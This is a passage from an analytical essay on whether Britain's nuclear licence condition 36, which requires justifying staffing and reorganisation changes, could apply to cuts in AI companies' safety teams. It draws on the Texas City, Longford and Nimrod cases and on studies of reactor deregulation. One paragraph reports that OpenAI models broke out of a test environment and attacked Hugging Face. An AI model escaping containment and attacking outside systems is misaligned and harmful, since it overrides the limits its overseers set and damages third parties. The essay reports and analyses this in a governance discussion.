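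Ontario Hydro, which ran most of Canada's reactors, is a real case of delayed damage. From 1997 it laid up seven of them because of a backlog of maintenance and repairs, which Nuclear Engineering International attributed largely to cost-cutting and the loss of experienced staff that followed. The decline came to light and the reactors stopped before anybody was hurt, which supporters of judging performance could cite in their favour. But it was an expensive way to learn that the company had lost too many people. A backlog is also one of the easier problems to see, whereas the corrosion at Davis-Besse went unnoticed while the NRC's indicators were green.

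After the Davis-Besse incident, the NRC closely examined the company's organisation as well as the reactor's damaged lid. When it allowed the reactor to restart in 2004, it ordered the company to pay for yearly outside assessments of its operations, engineering, safety culture and handling of known problems. So American regulators do assess organisations, but usually after problems have appeared at the plant.

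The British approach has its own weakness, because the regulator has to judge a prediction. If ONR persuades a company to keep six engineers, the company pays their salaries, but nobody can find out whether the station would have managed without them. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency also admitted that methods for assessing safety culture were only starting to develop in 2004, and a regulator with poor methods could easily block a good change.

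Prior scrutiny is easiest to defend where the damage would be slow to appear and hard to repair, as with the metallurgists. It makes less sense for a change such as moving the procurement team into another department, because problems such as late orders would appear within weeks and the company could move the team back. SSR-2/2 allows both approaches, since it calls for operators to grade changes by their significance for safety. But neither its grading nor ONR's four categories directly account for how quickly a mistake would be noticed.

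## Do staff cuts and reorganisations make accidents more likely?

Investigators have blamed staff cuts and reorganisations for several well-known disasters. But economists who studied American nuclear power stations that had been sold to companies competing for profit found no general decline in safety, and perhaps an improvement.

### Longford and Texas City

On the morning of 25 September 1998, warm oil stopped flowing through part of Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, and a heat exchanger became so cold that its steel was brittle. When the operators restarted the flow, the steel cracked, and the escaping gas caught fire and exploded. Two people died, and the plant's customers went without gas for two weeks.

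Esso had moved its experienced engineers away from the site to save money and changed the supervisors' responsibilities. Tait and Whitehead write that it made both changes without an adequate risk assessment. They report that the official inquiry attributed the accident to operators' and supervisors' lack of knowledge and training, and that the engineers' move was a possible contributing factor. An engineer at the plant would have had time to warn the operators about the cold steel, but nobody can know whether the operators would have asked. A procedure like the one LC 36 requires would at least have made Esso decide who the operators should ask once the engineers had gone.

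The link is clearer at BP's Texas City refinery. In March 2005 workers there were restarting a unit that raised the octane rating of petrol. For over three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a tower without draining any out. By 1 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep instead of the usual six and a half. Within about 20 minutes it had overflowed, escaped through a vent and exploded. All 15 people who died were in or near temporary work trailers close to the unit.

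The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), which investigates chemical accidents, traced part of this to a decision six years earlier. After merging with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, BP ordered its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%. Texas City then cut the area's control room operators from two to one, and later gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. According to the Board's full report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), BP's own assessment was that running all three units normally took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift. That left about an hour and a half to manage a restart, which takes far more attention than normal running.

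The refinery had received several warnings about this:

| Date | Warning |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Staff fear that a minimum crew could not handle the kinds of upset the refinery has had before |
| 1999 | A review of the merger of the two control jobs recommends an extra operator to help with startups and shutdowns |
| 2001 | A review of adding the third unit calls for two operators at any planned startup or shutdown |
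| November 2004 | An experienced supervisor tells managers that the three units need two operators, particularly during upsets |
| January 2005 | Consultants report that staff think the cuts have gone beyond safe levels |

Managers brought in a second operator only for certain stages of a startup. By the day of the explosion, the sole operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. The supervisor had left because of a family emergency, and nobody with experience of the unit had taken over, although two technicians with that experience were working elsewhere in the refinery.

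The refinery's own management-of-change reviews in 1999 and 2001 identified the danger correctly, but managers made the changes without fully adopting the precaution of a second operator. A British licensee would call that precaution an enabler. Texas City is therefore evidence that an assessment can predict a real hazard, but that the prediction is no use if managers can ignore it. For larger changes, such as budget cuts and repeated reorganisations of its safety staff, the refinery generally did not use its management-of-change procedure.

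BP disputed the Board's view that budget cuts had harmed safety. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, a company spokesman pointed out that BP's own investigation had not named funding decisions as root causes. BP had an argument, because the tower's faulty gauge showed less than nine feet of liquid and a high-level alarm failed to sound. A second operator would have seen the same false reading. However, separate screens in the control system showed how much liquid was entering and leaving, and a rested colleague might well have compared the two. The faulty equipment was also partly linked to budget cuts, since an internal BP study in 2002 had blamed the refinery's poor condition on a decade of reduced maintenance spending.

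### Columbia, Nimrod and Tokaimura

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch, and managers had not obtained the pictures of the wing that some engineers wanted. The official investigation board also found organisational causes, including years of limited resources and schedule pressure. These pressures may explain why managers were too ready to accept the risk, but foam had been coming off shuttles since the first flights, long before the budget cuts of the 1990s.

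In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's independent review (2009) linked the loss to a long period of cuts and reorganisation. According to Tait and Whitehead, a 1998 defence review had called for a 20% cut in budgets. The RAF moved from specialist functions to project teams, outsourced more work and put engineers into leadership posts outside their specialism, which made it less clear who was responsible for safety. Haddon-Cave also found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard. The design fault was decades old and predated the reorganisation, but a less distracted organisation would have had a better chance of finding it.

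Tait and Whitehead also discuss the September 1999 nuclear accident at a uranium processing plant in Tokaimura, Japan. Workers poured far too much uranium solution into a tank and started a chain reaction. Three developed acute radiation sickness, and two later died. The company had restructured a year earlier under severe commercial pressure, which increased the crew's workload and introduced night shifts. The crew then lost its most experienced member to illness. The remaining workers, some inexperienced, wanted to finish quickly and bypassed the equipment designed to prevent a chain reaction.

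Of the five cases, Texas City has the best evidence that a cut contributed to the accident, because the missing operator had a specific task at the time. Tokaimura has the next best evidence. At Longford the link depends on a conversation that might never have taken place. For Columbia and Nimrod it depends on whether years of pressure affected many people's judgement, which is plausible but much harder to check.

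### American reactors under new owners

For most of their history, American nuclear power stations belonged to utilities that could pass their costs on to customers through prices approved by regulators. From the late 1990s, when many states opened their electricity markets to competition, these utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. The other reactors stayed with their regulated owners, so economists could compare the two groups.

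Davis and Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) found that deregulation and the mergers that came with it were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down. The study used 40 years of data on individual reactors (NBER, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, 2011). Karney's *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) repeated the analysis with more years of data and also found that reactors that had been sold produced more.

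Higher output does not prove safety, because a company can shorten a shutdown by doing less maintenance. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, therefore studied safety directly, using difference-in-differences. Suppose that unplanned shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the unsold ones. The estimated effect of the sales would be a reduction of only 0.1 a year, because shutdowns also fell by 0.3 at the reactors that were not sold.

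The study covered malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power, fires, serious enforcement actions by the NRC, and workers' exposure to radiation. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) reports that all four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, though the individual estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Hausman attributes the declines to the large profits a reactor earns while it runs, which give an owner who depends on market prices a strong reason to avoid any incident that could shut it down.

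Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the results for malfunctions, which they describe as unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect. It was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. These findings cast doubt on the improvement, but they did not report that the sales had made the reactors less safe. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*.

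### Airlines, railways and British nuclear power

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned a broader study while many of the sales were still under way. *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, published by Vicki Bier and colleagues in 2001, covers American airlines, American railways and British nuclear power. In each industry the government had relaxed economic controls or sold companies but kept safety regulation. The researchers reviewed published work and interviewed managers, regulators and union representatives, but did no statistical analysis of their own. The NRC had asked them to concentrate on possible harm, so their long list of problems does not mean that deregulation was harmful on balance.

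American railways cut their workforce by roughly half. At the same time, they were allowed to abandon unprofitable routes and increased their yearly capital spending on track almost fivefold. Accidents caused by bad track fell sharply. But federal investigators named inadequate staffing and fatigue as contributing factors in some major accidents, and the merger of the Union Pacific and Southern Pacific railways led to serious safety problems.

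Airlines also had better safety records after deregulation, though their records had already been improving for decades. One study found that airlines waited longer between engine overhauls without having more engine failures, presumably because they concentrated on the repairs that mattered most. In both industries, companies that were losing money tended to have worse safety records, and the link was strongest for small companies.

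Bier and colleagues found that competition made nuclear managers in Britain pay more attention to keeping equipment reliable and complying with regulations, because shutdowns were expensive. Bier and colleagues also raised concerns about contractors and lost expertise, but these concerns come largely from the NII and its audits, including its audit of British Energy, so they add little independent support for the NII's conclusions.

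### Why inquiries and statistics can disagree

Accident investigators start with an accident and look for its causes, and they seldom examine companies that made similar cuts and had no accident. If four-fifths of refineries had cut staff in the 1990s, about four-fifths of later refinery accidents would have followed a cut, even if the cuts were harmless. Investigators also know that an accident followed, which can make an ordinary budget decision look reckless.

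Detailed evidence can partly answer this objection. People inside the refinery had described the danger and asked for a second operator before the explosion, so the case against BP does not depend only on the order of events. But this evidence does not show how often a refinery with one operator instead of two will have an explosion.

The reactor studies include plants that had no accident, but they report average effects, which can hide a few owners under whom safety got worse. Suppose 45 of 50 sold reactors had 10% fewer malfunctions and the other five had 50% more. The average would fall by 4%, and the sales would appear to have improved safety, although a regulator would be more interested in the five reactors that got worse.

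The studies also measure fairly minor events. Hausman assumes that these become more common as the risk of a disaster rises, which is reasonable when the risk comes from badly maintained pumps but less so when it comes from losing skills that a station rarely uses. Half of the sales were complete by about 2001, so Hausman's 2014 paper could follow most of the sold reactors for little more than a decade, which may be too short to reveal a slow loss of expertise.

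More importantly, selling a reactor is not the same as cutting its staff. A new owner might dismiss clerks and hire engineers, or bring in experts from its other stations. Bier and colleagues suggest that a company with several stations may be able to keep specialists that a smaller one could not afford. A study of ownership would then measure the combined effect of the benefit from better management and any harm from job cuts.

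Hausman also thinks the result depends on a strong safety regulator that can shut a dangerous reactor, and that it might not hold at a station close to closure, where the owner has less future profit to lose. The statistics are therefore a poor argument for weakening regulation, but they are evidence against the view that pressure to make money always makes nuclear power more dangerous.

### Which cuts are most dangerous?

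The size of a staff cut is a poor guide to its danger. Railways cut half their jobs while their track became safer, but the most harmful cut at Texas City may have been the loss of one operator from a control desk. A percentage limit on job cuts would probably have allowed the loss of that operator and blocked some harmless changes on the railways.

The speed of change is a better warning sign. Managers going through a merger may have to learn new jobs, work with new colleagues and find savings at the same time. edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger* quotes Bier as saying, "We found that the rate of change with deregulation can create safety problems." Bier added that the transition was especially risky. None of the studies gives a safe speed, though, so the evidence supports monitoring fast changes closely more than setting any fixed timetable.

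The type of work a company cuts probably matters most. Under competition, safety seems to hold up best where it also helps a company make money, as good railway track and reliable reactors do. Spare staff for emergencies bring in no money on most days, so a company that judges its staffing by how well it copes on a normal day will find them easy to cut. In 1994 consultants advised Amoco on matching the staffing of the most efficient refineries. They estimated that cutting jobs by 31% at Texas City and another refinery would save $42–61 million, but it would leave "lean" crews with no extra people for absences or emergency shutdowns.

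### The missing evidence on licence condition 36

Nobody can say how many accidents LC 36 has prevented. The regulator attached it to every British site licence at once, so there is no similar group of sites without it for comparison. Comparing the years before and after 1999 would not help much, because the reactors also aged, electricity prices collapsed and British Energy changed owners. American stations are a poor comparison group because most British reactors were of a different design.

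The chemical industry might offer a better comparison. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites a 2002 survey of American chemical companies in which only 44% included organisational changes in their management of change. A researcher could compare these companies' later safety records with those of the other 56%. But careful companies are more likely both to assess their reorganisations and to maintain their plant, so they might have had fewer accidents even without the assessments.

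Licensees could at least check how accurate their own predictions are. Each justification for a staff cut contains a forecast, for example that 18 engineers will be able to do the work without extra overtime. If licensees pooled a few hundred of these forecasts and compared them with what happened two years later, they would learn how often they underestimate the work and for which kinds of change. The comparison would show whether companies are usually right when they say they have enough people, but it would not measure the risk of a nuclear accident.

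## Could the same test be applied to cuts in AI companies' safety teams?

Companies that develop advanced AI have safety teams to find out whether their models are dangerous and work out what to do if they are. Unlike a nuclear licensee, an AI company can break up such a team without first justifying the decision to a regulator. OpenAI has closed or reorganised several of its safety teams since 2024, and has generally said the work would continue elsewhere in the company.

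David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he wants AI companies to copy the layers of backup and slow, careful planning that stop one person's mistake at a nuclear plant from causing a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," Robinson wrote. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models. As reported, Robinson's comparison is general and does not deal with reorganisations, so applying LC 36 to reorganisations at AI companies goes further than his proposal.

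### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of its computing power, a large commitment because, as Lawfare points out, computing is its main expense. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI then dissolved the team and said it was integrating the work with its other research.

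Leike complained that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). According to Lawfare, the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. That is a lot to infer from one reorganisation, and Leike had just left after a long disagreement with the company's leaders. A record of how much computing power the team needed and received would have settled part of the argument.

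Another team, AGI Readiness, closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. It had worked on policies to help both the company and society, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and moved its seven members to other teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls this team the successor to Superalignment, but Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes its job as promoting the company's mission of making AI benefit everyone. Those two jobs are very different, so the number of teams closed is a poor measure of how much safety work has stopped.

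OpenAI went further in July 2026, when it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a product. Both could be right, because a team can gain influence over a model's design and still have less freedom to object to its release.

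The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, at the end of the month. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI replied: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the company, the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. OpenAI also called the change a deeper integration of safety into development, according to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story. The newspaper and the company mostly agree about who does the work but disagree about whether the result is still a team.

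The timing made the change harder to judge. Earlier in July, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that experts think the models may have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development. A reorganisation during the investigation could leave it unclear who must decide whether the models have reached that level.

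### Resignations and other developers

Some of OpenAI's losses came from individual resignations rather than reorganisations. In August 2024, after a series of these, a former researcher told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of very advanced AI were being "increasingly marginalized". OpenAI may also have lost knowledge when Robinson left. According to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Robinson led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model releases. A nuclear licensee would ask who else knows the reasons behind the policy.

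According to the same article, OpenAI said it parted with three other safety researchers that autumn because they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had led the mission alignment team, said the company had not disclosed enough for outsiders to judge whether this was justified.

In 2023 Meta also split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to groups working on generative AI, while Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team but kept a central Office of Responsible AI. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). His resignation was not a cut to the team, and under LC 36 it would matter mainly if Anthropic had no qualified successor.

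### What AI rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest to the first paragraph of LC 36. Companies that sign it undertake to decide who is responsible for managing the most serious risks and to give those people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Including computing power improves on LC 36 for this purpose, since Leike said the Superalignment team lacked it. Signing is voluntary, though companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

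The code also describes one way to satisfy its rules on responsibility, which is to have an executive who does not run research or product development monitor the risks. Putting research and safety under one vice-president seems to move away from this arrangement, but OpenAI, which signed the code, may have another executive monitoring the risks or comply in some other way.

Three American states have passed laws on the largest developers:

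- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including their internal governance. If they make a material change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.
- **New York's RAISE Act**, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published framework, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours.
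- **Illinois's SB 315** takes effect at the same time and adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

None of these laws, nor the European code, appears to require a company to justify a cut to its safety staff beforehand, or to give a regulator the power to halt one. The Californian rule on changes comes closest, but it covers changes to the framework, not the organisation, and the company can explain them afterwards. If the framework never mentioned a particular team, the company could dissolve that team without changing the framework. An auditor working under the Illinois law might find that nobody was doing a test promised in the framework, but possibly not until months after the testers had moved to other work.

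SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but its main protection is for employees whose job includes assessing or managing catastrophic risks. An engineer moved from a safety team to a product group might lose that protection just when they had something to report.

Outside evaluators gained more access in autumn 2026. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each of which works within an agreed scope. Neither company appears to have asked the evaluators to judge whether it has enough safety staff, or to have promised them advance notice of a reorganisation. Evaluators who work alongside the staff would probably hear about one but could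 not delay it.

### Dissolving a team of 20

Suppose an AI developer plans to dissolve its 20-person safety team and move four members to each of its five product groups. The company announces that nobody will lose their job and that safety will become part of everyone's work.

ONR's examples of a Category 2 change include a significant cut to a team with a safety role and a significant transfer of key safety responsibilities. Cutting the team from 20 people to none fits both, even if all 20 still work for the company. The developer might argue that this only moves responsibilities between departments, which is one of ONR's examples of a Category 3 change, but the responsibilities being moved are key safety ones. The product groups' promise to continue the work would not lower the category, because ONR ignores precautions at this stage.

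The developer would then have to list what the team does and who will do it afterwards:

| Function | People now | Proposed owner | Needed before the team dissolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test new models for dangerous abilities | 8 | Each product group, for its own models | Evidence that the groups find what the team would have found |
| Monitor models in use | 5 | Each product group | A rota that covers nights and weekends |
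| Investigate incidents | 3 | The group whose model was involved | An investigator from outside that group |
| Advise on whether to release a model | 2 | The head of each product group | An adviser who does not depend on the launch and can go to the board |
| Study the risks of future models | 2 | Nobody | An owner, or a reasoned decision to stop |

Nobody is responsible for the last function, probably because no single product needs it. The head of a product group is responsible for the release advice, but has a conflict of interest because they may have promised customers a launch date. ONR's list of risky changes includes downgrading the head of safety so that the board loses independent advice. Dissolving the team could have the same effect, even if nobody's title changed.

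The amount of safety work can also fall while the headcount stays the same. If each of the 20 people now spends 30% of their time on product features, together they do the safety work of only 14 full-time staff. Suppose also that two of them are biologists who used to check each other's judgement on whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen. If they join different groups, those two groups each have a singleton expert and the other three have no biologist.

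The developer could test the plan further against a realistic emergency, such as a model that one group is testing getting into another company's computers late on a Saturday. The developer should be able to say who would notice, who could stop the test, and who would decide whether to pause work on related models in the other four groups. A single team could answer all three questions with one phone list, but with five groups, each might assume that another was dealing with the emergency.

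The developer has an advantage over a power station in testing the most important enabler. It can give the product groups an old model in which the safety team once found a dangerous ability, without telling them about the ability, and see whether they find it. A nuclear licensee can test its operators on a simulator, but it has nothing similar for most of its engineers. Success with an old model would not prove that the groups could recognise a new kind of danger, so the safety team should also work alongside them on the next release and compare results.

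At a British nuclear site, an independent reviewer, a safety committee and ONR could all object before the change. The AI developer has only its own reviewers and board. Without a new law, it could send the proposal to outside evaluators four weeks in advance and publish their comments, but it could still ignore them.

OpenAI has publicly answered some of these questions about Preparedness. It named three areas of risk and the executive their leaders report to, but only after the *Financial Times* published its story. In its statement to The Next Web, the company did not say what had to be in place before the change or who could have stopped it. It may have considered both carefully. If so, a short document written beforehand would have let it show this.

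### Where the comparison is weak

The biggest difference is that no AI developer holds a licence to which a regulator could attach such a condition. A developer could adopt a change procedure voluntarily, but a voluntary procedure is most likely to fail when the company is in a hurry, and Robinson complained that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), a Bloomberg story, also quotes Robinson as saying that the company "has thrived by trial and error". A company that reorganised a safety team by trial and error would learn whether the change was safe only after the team had gone.

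There is also no settled list of what an AI safety team must do. A nuclear licensee can start from faults that engineers have studied for decades, whereas AI researchers have disagreed about whether some of the dangers exist. Fortune's 2024 article noted that the prominent researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered the threat to humanity overhyped. A regulator would struggle to write a baseline that all AI researchers accepted, but it could instead hold each company to its own published framework. For example, a company that promises to test whether each of its models can help people make biological weapons needs someone who can do those tests.

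Work at an AI company changes much faster than at a power station. A list of posts could be out of date within months, so the baseline should list functions and skills instead. A nuclear licensee might review the change a year later, but that would be far too slow for a developer that releases a new model every few weeks. The developer could review it after the next release.

AI systems now do some of the testing, which makes staffing harder to judge. Suppose the developer wants to replace six of its eight testers with an AI system that runs the same tests overnight. As with the power station's automatic valve, the developer would have to justify both the new system and the smaller team. The two remaining testers would have to know when the system had missed something, which is the old problem of the intelligent customer. If the system is a version of the model it is testing, it may share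 a blind spot with that model that a person would not have. The developer could plant known faults to measure how many the system finds, and keep the six testers until it has the results.

### Would it keep useless teams alive?

Any rule about safety staff could protect teams that no longer do anything useful, such as one that has spent two years testing a kind of model the company has stopped making. Chen's argument for integration is even stronger. If safety staff see a model only at the end, they may find problems that would have been easier to fix six months earlier. A law that required every developer to keep a separate team of at least 20 would prevent developers from trying something better.

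LC 36 sets no such minimum. It requires a justification, which can be that the work no longer exists, as with the operations posts EDF cut at Hunterston B. An AI developer could justify dissolving the obsolete team in a few pages that listed the team's tests, explained why nobody needed them and named who would take over any remaining work.

The requirement would still somewhat favour the existing structure, because a manager can keep a useless team without having to write anything. British regulators partly dealt with this by making licensees justify the organisation they already had. A developer that did the same might find that its 20 people were in the wrong jobs, or that it needed 30.

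Delay is a fairer objection. Four weeks' notice is a long time for a company that reorganises as often as OpenAI did in 2026, and some of the delayed changes will make the models safer. ONR's guidance provides for temporary changes with a fixed end date, a review and a way to reverse them, which would suit such a company. The invented developer could move its 20 people for one release and keep the old team's budget and reporting line until it had compared the results. The team would be much harder to reassemble after a year in five product groups with new managers and deadlines.
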